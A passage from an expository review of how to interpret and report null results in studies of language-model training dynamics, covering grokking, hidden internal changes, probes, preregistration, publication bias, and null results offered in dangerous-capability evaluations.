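This loss can also produce a misleading null result about mechanism. At a checkpoint where the transformer answered every test question correctly, six frequencies held about 89% of the energy in its embeddings. At a later checkpoint with 60% accuracy, the same six held 12%. Someone who examined only the later checkpoint could conclude that the network had learned addition without the Fourier structure, although the structure was present at the earlier checkpoint.

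The late loss of accuracy also means that whether a run counts as grokked depends on the scoring rule. Ootani's first study scored each network by its best accuracy at any point, so a network that reached 100% and ended at 60% would count as grokked. If the same 70% threshold were applied to the final checkpoint, that network would count as a failure. Song and Ye's runs stopped as soon as both accuracies reached 99%, so they can't show whether any of those models would have lost the ability later.

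Nobody yet knows how common such losses are. Prakash and Martin do not report how many of their runs collapsed. In the digit experiment, a weight decay of 0.01 kept test accuracy only slightly below its peak, so the finding may apply mainly to networks trained with little or no weight decay.

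## Flat curves above internal change

A null result applies only to the quantity the researchers measured. A model's average loss can stay flat while individual skills, or the internal activity that produces its answers, change. An internal measure can also change a great deal without affecting what the model can do. Using a null result in one of these quantities to draw a conclusion about another requires separate evidence that the two change together.

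### A hundred skills in one loss curve

Suppose a model learns 100 skills over 100,000 steps, one every 1,000 steps, and each skill lowers the total loss by 0.01. Each skill arrives abruptly, with a transition width of 500 steps. The total loss then falls from 4 to 3 and stays within 0.005 of a straight line. Its transition width is 80,000 steps, 160 times that of any single skill. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging over runs that jump at different times, but here all the jumps occur in one run.

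Noise makes the individual steps in the loss even harder to see. If each measurement has a random error of 0.01, detecting one step with 80% power takes about 16 measurements on each side of it. These measurements must all fit into the few hundred training steps before the model learns the neighbouring skills.

The smooth total rules out a single skill worth 0.1, or ten small skills learned at once, because either would have left a visible drop. But if all 100 skills had improved slowly from the first step to the last, the total would have been the same straight line. Researchers have to split the loss to find out which happened.

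Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by token and by direction of movement in the model's weight space. At regular points in training, they looked for the direction in which the loss curved most sharply. For each token, they estimated how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. They then grouped tokens whose loss along the same direction changed at the same times.

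One test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss levelled off around step 1,000. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves produced no group whose sharpest bend came after that step. When the tokens were grouped by loss along single directions in parameter space, the sharpest bend came after step 1,000 in 35.5% of the groups. This second grouping also isolated carrying, a skill that the ordinary curves had not separated. In one of its groups, 97% of the tokens were digits that required a carry, while the highest share in any group from the ordinary curves was 51%.

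Biderman and colleagues summarize this work as showing breakthroughs that become visible when one splits the loss by type of sample. In the addition model, that split alone revealed no breakthroughs. The late bends appeared only when the loss was also split by direction. Movement in one direction can lower the loss on a token while movement in another raises it, and the ordinary loss on the grouped tokens was smoother than their loss along single directions. The study is therefore evidence of hidden events in components of the loss, but not of sudden improvements in the model's carrying.

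The figure of 35.5% is also weaker evidence of abruptness than it seems. Like the CUSUM method, the formula gives a bend for every curve, however gentle. Random directions produced late bends in only 3.1% of groups, so the grouping alone does not create them. However, the researchers chose the other directions for their sharp curvature at particular checkpoints, mostly after step 1,000. A stricter control would apply the method to a skill that a model demonstrably learns gradually. The method will be difficult to extend to large models because it needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in this experiment).

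### Features that form while the loss is flat

Even the loss on a single skill can stay flat while a model makes progress, because the model may build part of a procedure before that part improves any answer. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained 18,544 small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and multiplication, graph search, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. On six tasks, the lowest loss at each compute budget barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell steeply. Individual training runs showed the same pattern. Loss has no threshold, so an all-or-nothing metric can't have created these drops.

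The researchers then looked inside the models for intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They also trained probes on networks with random weights, because a probe can sometimes succeed by using patterns in the input that the network itself doesn't use.

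For several features, the probes beat this baseline while the task loss was still flat or falling slowly. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. Other features, such as the largest sum ending at the current position in the list, formed only as the loss fell or afterward, so the probes did not simply find whatever the researchers looked for.

Some of the progress during the quiet period may have changed the outputs, but too little to notice in the average loss. In the addition task, the features formed first at the early positions of the answer. If a model that outputs a 17-bit sum learns only the first bit, its average loss falls by about 6%, which is easy to overlook in a plot that spans several orders of magnitude. Plotting the task loss separately for each position would show how much of the progress was invisible in the outputs.

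The researchers tested whether trained models used the quiet features by shifting the internal activity just far enough that the probe could no longer distinguish a 0 from a 1. They compared the effect on accuracy with that of removing random directions. The table gives the difference for addition, in percentage points.

| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
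| Carry | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 |

After the direction was removed, all 1,000 test answers stayed correct, so the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. A model can't add two numbers without information about the first, so the null result shows only that the model didn't need this direction in this layer. Perhaps it could get the bit from the input by another route.

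The researchers removed features from models that already solved most or all of the test problems. The large effects therefore show that trained models use the carry, but not that its early version caused the later fall in the loss. Testing that would require stopping the feature from forming and checking whether the loss still falls.

### Earlier evidence from grammar and grokking

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured how well its attention heads picked out grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This score spiked at about step 20,000. Accuracy on a grammar benchmark jumped only afterwards, and both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The jumps remained when the team used continuous metrics.

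The team then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on the grammar benchmark, compared with 74% for ordinary models. With three seeds per condition, the difference is only about twice its standard error. Since 67% is well above chance, models can learn some grammar without this structure. The timing is better evidence for the link, because when the researchers moved the attention spike by temporarily suppressing the structure, the jump in grammar still came after it.

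A comparison of finished models would have missed this. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in seed, the attention score correlated with neither the loss nor the grammar score. But all 25 had developed the structure, and their attention scores ranged only from about 0.38 to 0.46. A null correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about what a model without the structure could learn.

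Grokking is the best-known case of internal progress under a flat curve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network performs modular addition. From this they derived progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a network's internals that change steadily as a mechanism forms. They reported that the generalizing mechanism grew gradually while test performance was still poor. Test accuracy rose sharply as the completed mechanism took over, and the network then shed the components it had used for memorizing.

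Barez and colleagues also note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A measure built this way will almost certainly be higher at the end of the run than at the start, because researchers chose it for what the finished network contains, so only its path in between can be surprising. Researchers also can't use it as a warning the first time a model learns a skill, because they can't build it until the model has succeeded. A network that finds a different solution, as Ootani's small networks may have done, could score low on it throughout the run.

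### An early sign that appears in every run

An early sign that required no knowledge of the mechanism would be more useful. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, proposes RankMe, which measures how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively uses on a task:

RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

The sᵢ are the normalized singular values, which sum to 1 and give the relative strength of activity in each direction. If activity is spread equally over k directions, RankMe is k.

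Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In every model, RankMe collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic), the collapse came before accuracy reached 50% in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed, with three seeds per size.

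This record is much weaker evidence than it seems. The collapse happened on every task, and Billa had sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them. An early collapse would therefore come before learning on the hard tasks even if the two were unrelated. The collapse is useful as a warning only if it is less common when the skill never arrives.

In Billa's tests on Pythia, an early collapse in RankMe was not always followed by lasting improvement on a task. Pythia-2.8B scored 0% on a logical deduction task up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its RankMe had collapsed to 7.8 at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, so Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps. RankMe also collapsed in the 410-million-parameter model, to 6.8, but that model's score peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Anyone who relied on the collapse as a sign of later learning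 would have expected both models to learn the task.

On seven easier benchmarks, RankMe also collapsed, but Billa found no early sign of learning in any of three Pythia models. The proposed explanation is that models learn easy tasks during the collapse, which leaves no time for a warning. This is plausible, but it lets the theory fit either outcome, because a task counts as hard or easy depending on whether a warning appeared. Researchers could test the theory by fixing each task's difficulty in advance, using some criterion other than when the model learned it.

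The result also depends on how one dates the arrival of a skill. Billa tried dating it to the point where the log-probability of the right answer had made half of its total improvement. By this definition, the collapse came first for all hard tasks in the smallest model but for only 22% of them in the model with 85 million parameters. Billa reasonably objects to this definition because the models still got at most about 15% of answers right at that point. But where the collapse didn't come first, the outputs had improved considerably before this supposed early sign appeared.

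Billa also used linear probes to look for hidden knowledge. Just before the smallest model learned to add two-digit numbers, a probe could read 75% of the answer tokens from its internal activity, but the model gave the right answer 43% of the time. The probe is scored per token and the model per whole answer, so these scores aren't comparable. By the formula p^L, 75% per digit gives 42% for a three-digit sum, so the difference in scoring could explain the entire gap.

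### A hidden change that was mostly a change of scale

A probe's accuracy can also be flat because it has reached its ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. A probe distinguishing morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") reached 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed near 95% through step 36,000. Accuracy that high leaves little room to measure further improvement, so the flat curve is an uninformative null.

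Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the internal activity could tolerate before the probe's accuracy fell below 60%. This tolerance dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of this apparent change in what the model represented was a change in the overall strength of its activity, because a given amount of noise disturbs weak activity more than strong activity. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the strength of each layer's activity at each checkpoint, the tolerance was nearly constant, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

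A similar decline in tolerance, for sentences whose moral meaning depends on several words together, had passed a preregistered test. The test counted a decline as real if the tolerance fell between steps 7,000 and 30,000 by at least 1.0 and by more than the spread between seeds. The tolerance fell by 2.2, and the spread was at most 0.84. This decline also disappeared with scaled noise, which shows that a preregistered test can still measure the wrong thing.

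The paper recommends scaled noise for comparing different layers, but its data suggest that comparing checkpoints at the same layer also requires it, even though the paper considers unscaled noise safe there. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the unscaled tolerance fell by a factor of three or more in early, middle and late layers. Scaling removed these declines, which it could hardly have done unless the strength of each layer's activity had changed during training.

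### When "the change was hidden" becomes an excuse

A model can change internally while its performance curve stays flat, and this gives every theory of sudden learning an easy defence. If a theory predicts a jump and a study finds none, its supporters can reply that the jump was hidden. No result could contradict that reply, because training changes the weights at every step and so something inside the model is always changing. Searching for the hidden jump afterwards doesn't help much. If researchers try 20 independent internal measures and each has a 10% chance of bending at the right time by coincidence, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

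A claim of hidden progress is credible only if researchers specify in advance which quantity should change, in which direction, and when. They may derive the measure from one fully trained network, as long as they then apply it unchanged to other runs.

The measure must also be able to stay unchanged, and the best way to check this is to include runs that never acquire the skill. Suppose a measure moves in 90% of runs that later learn a skill and in 30% of runs that never do. Seeing it move triples the odds that the skill is coming, and seeing no movement divides them by seven. A measure that moves in every run leaves the odds unchanged. Howe's previous-token head can fail to form, but it also formed in runs that could not learn to copy, so its appearance does not guarantee the skill. Untrained networks are another useful comparison. Biderman and colleagues cite two popular interpretability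 methods that gave plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

Finally, the claim needs a causal test, preferably during training. Chen and colleagues explain that removing a structure from a finished model is weaker evidence. Removal can do damage even if the network never needed the structure, because the rest of the network may have adapted to it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one class of image. These neurons seemed likely to help explain how networks work, but later studies found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training.

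The studies of early signs meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Study | Quantity chosen independently of the run? | Could it have stayed still? | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | No, the groups came from the run itself | Yes, late bends were rare with random directions | None |
| Naidu and colleagues | Yes, from textbook algorithms | Yes, some features formed only when the loss fell | In trained models only |
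| Chen and colleagues | Yes, from earlier work on trained models | Yes, it did under the penalty | During training |
| Billa | Yes, a general measure | No, it moved in every run | Freezing layers early in training, with results that differed between seeds |

A theory about hidden processes can also gain support when researchers observe something new that it predicted. Barez and colleagues cite work by Varma and others that explains grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing mechanism. The theory predicted that some networks would generalize late but only partially, and that others would lose the ability to generalize after further training on fewer examples. Experiments could have contradicted either prediction but confirmed both.

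Better measurement sometimes overturns a null result. Before running any experiments, the Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text seen late in training. Their first experiments found that training order made no difference, but Biderman and colleagues report that later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Overturning the null result was legitimate because the prediction stayed the same and the new methods could also have produced a null result.

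If a well-powered study with a valid measurement finds no jump in the loss, researchers should accept that null result, whatever may have happened inside the model. A theory that predicted the jump was wrong about it. Its supporters may predict an internal change instead, but this is a new claim that needs its own evidence, and it is testable only if they name the quantity that should change. Researchers can then measure that quantity with an instrument that has passed a positive control, and should accept a null result there too. A developer may still act as if a hazardous skill were on its way because wrongly assuming otherwise could cause harm, but this precaution is not evidence of a hidden change.

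## Writing up a null result

Suppose the team from the addition study next asks whether a model can learn to multiply. Another group has trained one model with 400 million parameters, found that it could multiply three-digit numbers after 70,000 steps, and announced that models of this size learn to multiply. The team trains the same design with ten seeds for 100,000 steps each, saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and tests every checkpoint on the same 500 multiplication problems. None of the ten models learns to multiply. This null result is more or less informative depending partly on what the team decided before training and partly on what it reports.

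### Decisions before the first run

Preregistration means fixing a study's plan before the data exist. It is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, and *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for natural language processing (NLP). In a training-dynamics study, the plan should fix five things, because researchers who have seen the scores could change any of them to make a transition appear or disappear.

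| Choice | The team's plan | What the team could do if it chose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of products with every digit correct, plus the share of correct digits | Report only the metric that shows nothing |
| Threshold | A score of 15% | Raise it until no run passes |
| Detector, the rule that decides whether a run acquired the skill | Two neighbouring checkpoints at or above the threshold | Dismiss a short success as noise |
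| Checkpoint rule | Save and test every 1,000 steps | Leave out the checkpoints where a run succeeded |
| Stopping rule | Ten seeds, each to step 100,000 | Stop while the count is still zero |

The team decides that a model must reach at least 20% accuracy to count as being able to multiply. It sets the threshold lower, at 15%, so that a run that has reached 20% is unlikely to miss the threshold by chance. If the true accuracy is 20% at two neighbouring checkpoints, there is a more than 99% chance that both will score at least 15%.

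Li and Sreedhar (2026) made the same kinds of choices in *Natural Ungrokking*, a real study of rules that a model learns and then loses. Their 11.5-million-parameter model learned to continue prompts such as "Sue cried because" with "she" instead of the more common "he". It got 94% of such prompts right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500. Before reading the data, they fixed the smoothing, the 80% threshold for having learned the rule, and the part of the run that counts as its end. They also ruled out adding seeds after seeing a verdict. One run ended at 77%, and they could have counted it either way if they had chosen the threshold afterwards.

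Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed and 12 failed. They could not score the other eight because a measurement or an intervention had not met its validity conditions. Reporting only the 22 successes would have made the paper look more convincing, but readers would not have known how often the theory was wrong.

However, preregistration doesn't give a study statistical power. Li and Sreedhar also tried to restore the lost rule by adding supporting examples to the training text. They tested four doses with three seeds each, and none of the 12 runs recovered the rule. Neither did six more runs with the examples concentrated early or late in training. They conclude that adding support "cannot restore" the rule, but three failures at one dose are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Pooling all 18 runs, which assumes that every dose and schedule works equally well, only lowers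 that limit to 15%.

Researchers who use public checkpoints can still register a plan before they look at the data, even though the data already exist. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) froze its plans before downloading the weights of Pythia and two other model families. This keeps researchers from adjusting the analysis to fit the new scores, though what they have already read about Pythia may still shape the plan. *Response-Relevant Information* usefully reserves "preregistered" for choices made before any data were seen, and calls choices frozen after development if they were made on pilot runs and then left unchanged.

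A program can enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment runs only if the protocol file is byte-for-byte identical to the committed version.

### What ten failures support

The bound for zero successes implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 26% of runs of this design would learn to multiply within 100,000 steps. This contradicts the claim that models like this one usually do.

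The null result does not contradict what the other group observed. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs will all fail 11% of the time, so the other group may have had a lucky seed. The team had an 80% chance of seeing at least one success if 15% of runs succeed, and a 65% chance if 10% do. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 10%, the team would have needed 29 runs without a success.

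The limit covers only what the team tested. A run might learn to multiply at step 130,000, or might have had the ability briefly. Because two checkpoints have to fall inside the period, the detector catches any ability that lasts at least 2,000 steps, half of those that last 1,500, and none that last less than 1,000. The models might succeed with a different prompt, such as one with a worked multiplication. They might also be improving in a way the main metric doesn't show, because it gives no credit for partly correct products.

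### Two versions of the result

The team could describe its result like this:

> Language models of this size do not learn to multiply. Across 1,000 checkpoints and 500,000 test answers, accuracy stayed below 2%, and we found no statistically significant transition (p > 0.05). Our large-scale evaluation fails to replicate earlier work and shows that the reported emergence was an artifact.

Every number in that paragraph is correct. A sound version is longer:

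> None of ten runs of a 400-million-parameter model learned to multiply three-digit numbers within 100,000 steps. Our preregistered criterion for learning was a score of at least 15% on 500 products at two consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. At 95% confidence, at most 26% of runs of this design would meet it within 100,000 steps. The highest score at any checkpoint was 1.4%. It was 1.2% before we changed the scoring program, after seeing the outputs, to accept commas in numbers. A copy of the model that we trained directly on multiplication scored 94% on the same test. If a run had reached a true accuracy of 20% at two consecutive checkpoints, we would have detected it more than 99% of the time. The share of correct digits rose gradually from 22% to 41% on average, and was still rising at the end of eight runs. All ten runs reached step 100,000, one after a crash and restart. We cannot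 rule out learning after step 100,000, an ability that lasted less than 2,000 steps, or success with other prompts.

The misleading version opens with a claim about all models of this size, however they are trained. The sound version states the design, the budget and the criterion, and replaces "do not learn" with an upper limit on how often the models learn.

The question was how often a run succeeds, so the relevant sample size is ten runs. Citing the 1,000 checkpoints and 500,000 answers makes the evidence seem much stronger than it is. So does the p-value, because a broken test would also have shown no significant transition. The sound version reports the result of the positive control and the power instead.

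The most serious omission is the share of correct digits, which the team calculated. It suggests that the models were getting better at multiplication when training stopped. Readers who know this will take the possibility of later learning much more seriously.

The correction for commas made almost no difference, but readers can judge that only if they know about it. The positive control would not have caught the fault, because the specially trained copy learned from examples without commas and so never wrote any. The control in the replica-overlap study likewise shared the defect it was supposed to reveal.

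The team has no support for the word "artifact," because its own ten failures give no information about how the other group measured its model. To show that the other group's jump came from its metric, the team would have to score that group's checkpoints under several metrics and compare the curves.

### What to report

The sound paragraph contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge the result. The same items apply to any null result about training.

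| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact claim the result denies | Readers otherwise extend the result to other models, longer training and related skills |
| The smallest effect of interest, and why | Nobody can say whether a study was sensitive enough without knowing what it had to detect |
| Every metric computed, including those that disagreed | With enough metrics, one of them will nearly always show nothing |
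| The checkpoint schedule | It determines how short a transition or a temporary ability the study could see |
| The number of seeds and any unfinished runs | The seeds set the limit on the success rate, and a run that stopped early is a failure only up to that point |
| A positive control | It distinguishes a missing skill from a broken test |
| Power, for the detector and threshold actually used | It turns "we found nothing" into a statement about which effects are unlikely |
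| The verdict: supported null, uninformative null or no verdict | Later authors will cite the result in one sentence, and this tells them what that sentence can be |

Stating the exact claim is the easiest item and probably the one researchers most often neglect. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparable custom in language research, the Bender rule, under which authors name the languages they studied. Many papers use "language models" to mean models trained mostly on English. If a null result comes from a 400-million-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, the abstract should include those details, because many readers will read nothing else.

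The verdict should also state the claim it applies to. The multiplication study is a supported null against the claim that at least 30% of runs learn the task within the budget, but it is uninformative about whether at least 5% do, because all ten runs would fail 60% of the time if the success rate were 5%.

### When the plan changes

Researchers may change the plan because a machine failed, a program had a bug, or the plan was mistaken, as long as readers can see what changed and when. For each deviation, the report should give what the plan specified, what the researchers did instead, whether they had seen the results by then, and what the original rule would have produced. In the sound paragraph, the sentence about commas gives all four in about 25 words.

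Some deviations matter much more than others, as two from *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* show. Opus and Lu had planned a control with shuffled labels, but realized that a network could still learn them, so they used random labels instead, which improved the control. They also saved their main checkpoints 499 and 999 epochs later than planned and never archived checkpoints every 500 epochs as they had planned, so nobody can make the comparison they registered without retraining the networks.

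A study needs a rule for failed runs, because researchers can always find a reason to try again. *Adversarial Test-Hardening* attempted one of its 15 experiments five times. Before the fifth attempt, it committed to recording the result as missing if the experiment failed again, which it did. In a study of emergence, rerunning seeds based on whether they learned would bias the success rate, for example upwards if only the seeds that failed to learn were rerun.

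Checks on the measurement can fail as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested its code on artificial data with known answers before analysing real data, and the code passed four of six checks. One failure was a fit that explained 99.78% of the variance when the plan required 99.9%. Reporting such a failure is better than quietly relaxing the requirement, because readers can then decide whether it matters.

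### Many metrics and many possible transitions

Testing many metrics creates false positives, but it also lets someone who hopes for a null result report only a metric that shows one. If a real transition occurred and each of 12 independent metrics had an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 93% chance that at least one would miss it. Naming a primary metric in advance and reporting the rest addresses both problems.

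The usual correction for multiple tests protects only against false positives, and it makes null results easier to get. With 12 metrics, dividing the 5% significance threshold by 12 raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 3.7 standard errors. Researchers should therefore calculate power at the corrected threshold. The claim that all 12 metrics stayed within their equivalence margins needs no correction, because it requires all 12 tests to succeed.

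Ootani's follow-up study of grokking shows how much statistical power a correction for multiple tests can remove. For each split of the data, Ootani calculated the highest accuracy any learner could expect to reach, then tested whether any of 144 runs exceeded its ceiling. None did so significantly after Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on until one fails. But each test had only 30 questions. A run with a ceiling of 71% would have counted as a violation only if it answered all 30 correctly, because 29 correct answers give a p-value of about 0.0005 and the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.00035. The mathematical argument for the ceiling is sound without this test, which could have detected only large violations.

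Ootani also found that the result depends on which score is tested. Four runs appeared to break the ceiling when the test used each run's best accuracy over about 150 evaluations instead of its final accuracy. The highest of 150 noisy scores is usually well above the true accuracy, so a test designed for a single score gives the wrong result.

The same problem arises when researchers look for a transition at every checkpoint. Dividing the 5% by the number of positions is too strict, but researchers can get a better threshold from the simulation used to measure power. They run the full search on many sets of simulated curves without a transition and record the strongest signal in each set. The threshold for the real data is the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This threshold accounts for every position, metric and seed, as long as the simulation includes them all.

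Researchers can also look for an effect in some runs and test it on the others. The multiplication team could explore five seeds, register the most promising step and metric, and test only that combination on the other five. Li and Sreedhar went further and set aside 18 runs they had trained but not yet evaluated, to test registered predictions later. Those runs took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, so this precaution is practical for small models.

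### Why null results stay unpublished

Careful reporting of a null result doesn't help if the report is never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence from several fields that null results often go unreported. In one study of publicly funded social-science experiments, about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

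A journal accepts a registered report based on its question and methods, before the results exist. The gap between 96% and 44% probably overstates the format's effect, because researchers may choose it for hypotheses they already doubt. Still, a 96% success rate is hard to explain unless something filters out the failures.

There is similar evidence from one narrow area of machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of standard methods. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method and only four reported doing worse, but 60 of the 76 had used a weak version of the standard method for comparison. The review doesn't show how many null results about emergence have gone unpublished, but the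 incentives are much the same, since papers that report a sudden jump are more appealing than papers that don't find one.

Workshops are one place to publish a null result. The seventh Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, scheduled for October 2026, invited studies of how published results change with hardware or random initialization, which would cover much of the work on grok rates. The organizers of *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, a 2026 ICLR workshop on the failures of language models, asked for error bars, the compute budget, details of seeds and an investigation of why the method failed. The last request suits methods that were expected to work, but a team whose ten models didn't learn to multiply may be unable to explain why. Software engineering has a precedent in ICPC's *Replications and Negative Results (RENE)* track, where researchers with a successful method can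 publish the attempts that failed before it.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025), which shares three authors with the mirage paper, proposes a more prominent outlet. It argues that the large conferences have no official way to correct a paper after accepting it, so criticism ends up on blogs and social media, without review. In one of its examples, a researcher discovered that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competing method, and documented this only on Twitter.

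They acknowledge that refutations can also be wrong, and mention one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. So they would give the criticized paper's authors a role in the review. For the multiplication study, this could settle the question, because the other group could supply its seed and checkpoints. But the proposed track would favour criticism of influential papers, so it would do little for a null result that doesn't contradict an earlier paper.

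NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, instead made "Negative Results" one of five paper types for its main track. It tells reviewers that such a paper must be surprising and must do more than report that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. This is a reasonable way to ration space, but it won't remove publication bias, because acceptance still depends on how the result came out. For example, ten careful experiments that found no sign that a model could multiply would not qualify if most people already doubted that it could.

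Registered reports deal with this directly. They also bring criticism early enough to save money, which *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes as particularly valuable as computing costs rise. For example, a reviewer's warning that ten seeds can't rule out a 20% success rate would be much more useful before the team trained the models than afterwards.

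### The case against strict requirements

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that registration takes up authors' and reviewers' time, and that forms tend to grow longer every year. The sceptic also argues that much good research starts from curiosity about a model, with no hypothesis to register. If registered studies gain prestige, supervisors will steer students towards safe questions. Researchers can also explore the data first and register afterwards, so the rules would mainly burden honest researchers.

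The sceptic also argues that negative results are inherently harder to establish, because one setting is enough to show that a technique helps, whereas showing that it doesn't would require trying every setting. This is true of universal claims, but a null result doesn't have to be universal. Ten runs can establish, for example, "at most 26% of runs of this design within 100,000 steps".

Cost is the stronger objection. Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about 36 hours of processor time in total, but almost no one can afford ten full pretraining runs of a large model. If journals and conferences required ten seeds, a positive control and a power simulation of every study, most null results about large models would remain unpublished, and the literature would become more biased.

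In their dialogue, Søgaard and colleagues would let authors publish unregistered work if they label it exploratory, and would require registration only where false conclusions could do serious harm. This seems right for training studies. An exploratory null might read: "We trained two models, chose the metric after looking at the curves, and saw no jump." Two runs without a jump are compatible with a jump rate of up to 78%, so the result means little by itself. But if five groups each publish two such runs of the same design, the upper limit for the ten runs together falls to 26%. That limit holds only if groups that saw a jump publish at the same rate as those that didn't.

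A report with this label should still state the number of seeds, the checkpoint schedule and the metrics, which takes two sentences and no extra computing. Without these facts, readers could not tell a careless report from a careful one. Lee warns that many careless reports of failures could be worse than the current lack of reports.

### Reading a null result with missing details

Readers can often work out what a paper doesn't report. The number of runs gives an upper limit on the success rate, the number of questions gives the error of a score, and the checkpoint spacing gives the shortest change the study was sure to detect. Where a paper omits a number, a cautious reader assumes the least favourable case: a single seed, a test of the final checkpoint only, and a metric that the authors picked from several. If the claim still holds under these assumptions, the omission doesn't matter.

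A missing positive control is harder to make up for. A reader can look for indirect signs that the test worked, such as another model that scored well on it. If there are none, the result should barely change the reader's opinion.

The same approach applies when a developer offers a null result as reassurance about a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer reports that a new model "showed no ability" to break into a protected computer system because it tried 50 tasks once each and solved none. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is 5.8%. An attacker can try repeatedly, and at 5% per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

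The number of seeds matters less here if the claim is about this one finished model. The more important questions are whether the developer gave the model suitable tools, prompts and time, and whether the same setup succeeded with a model known to have the skill. If the developer uses the result to predict what the next training run will produce, differences between seeds matter again, and so does any training beyond the tested model's budget.

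The smallest effect of interest should also be based on the possible harm. A 2% success rate is negligible when the task is multiplying numbers but may be unacceptable when the task is attacking hospitals. Unless the developer says which rate would be unacceptable, readers can't tell what the test was supposed to rule out.

A developer's reassurance that a model lacks a capability is an uninformative null, or no verdict at all, if it omits the number of attempts, the prompts or the result of the positive control. The omission isn't evidence that the capability exists, but a regulator or customer can reasonably ask for these details before relying on the reassurance. A developer who ran the test properly will already have them on record.
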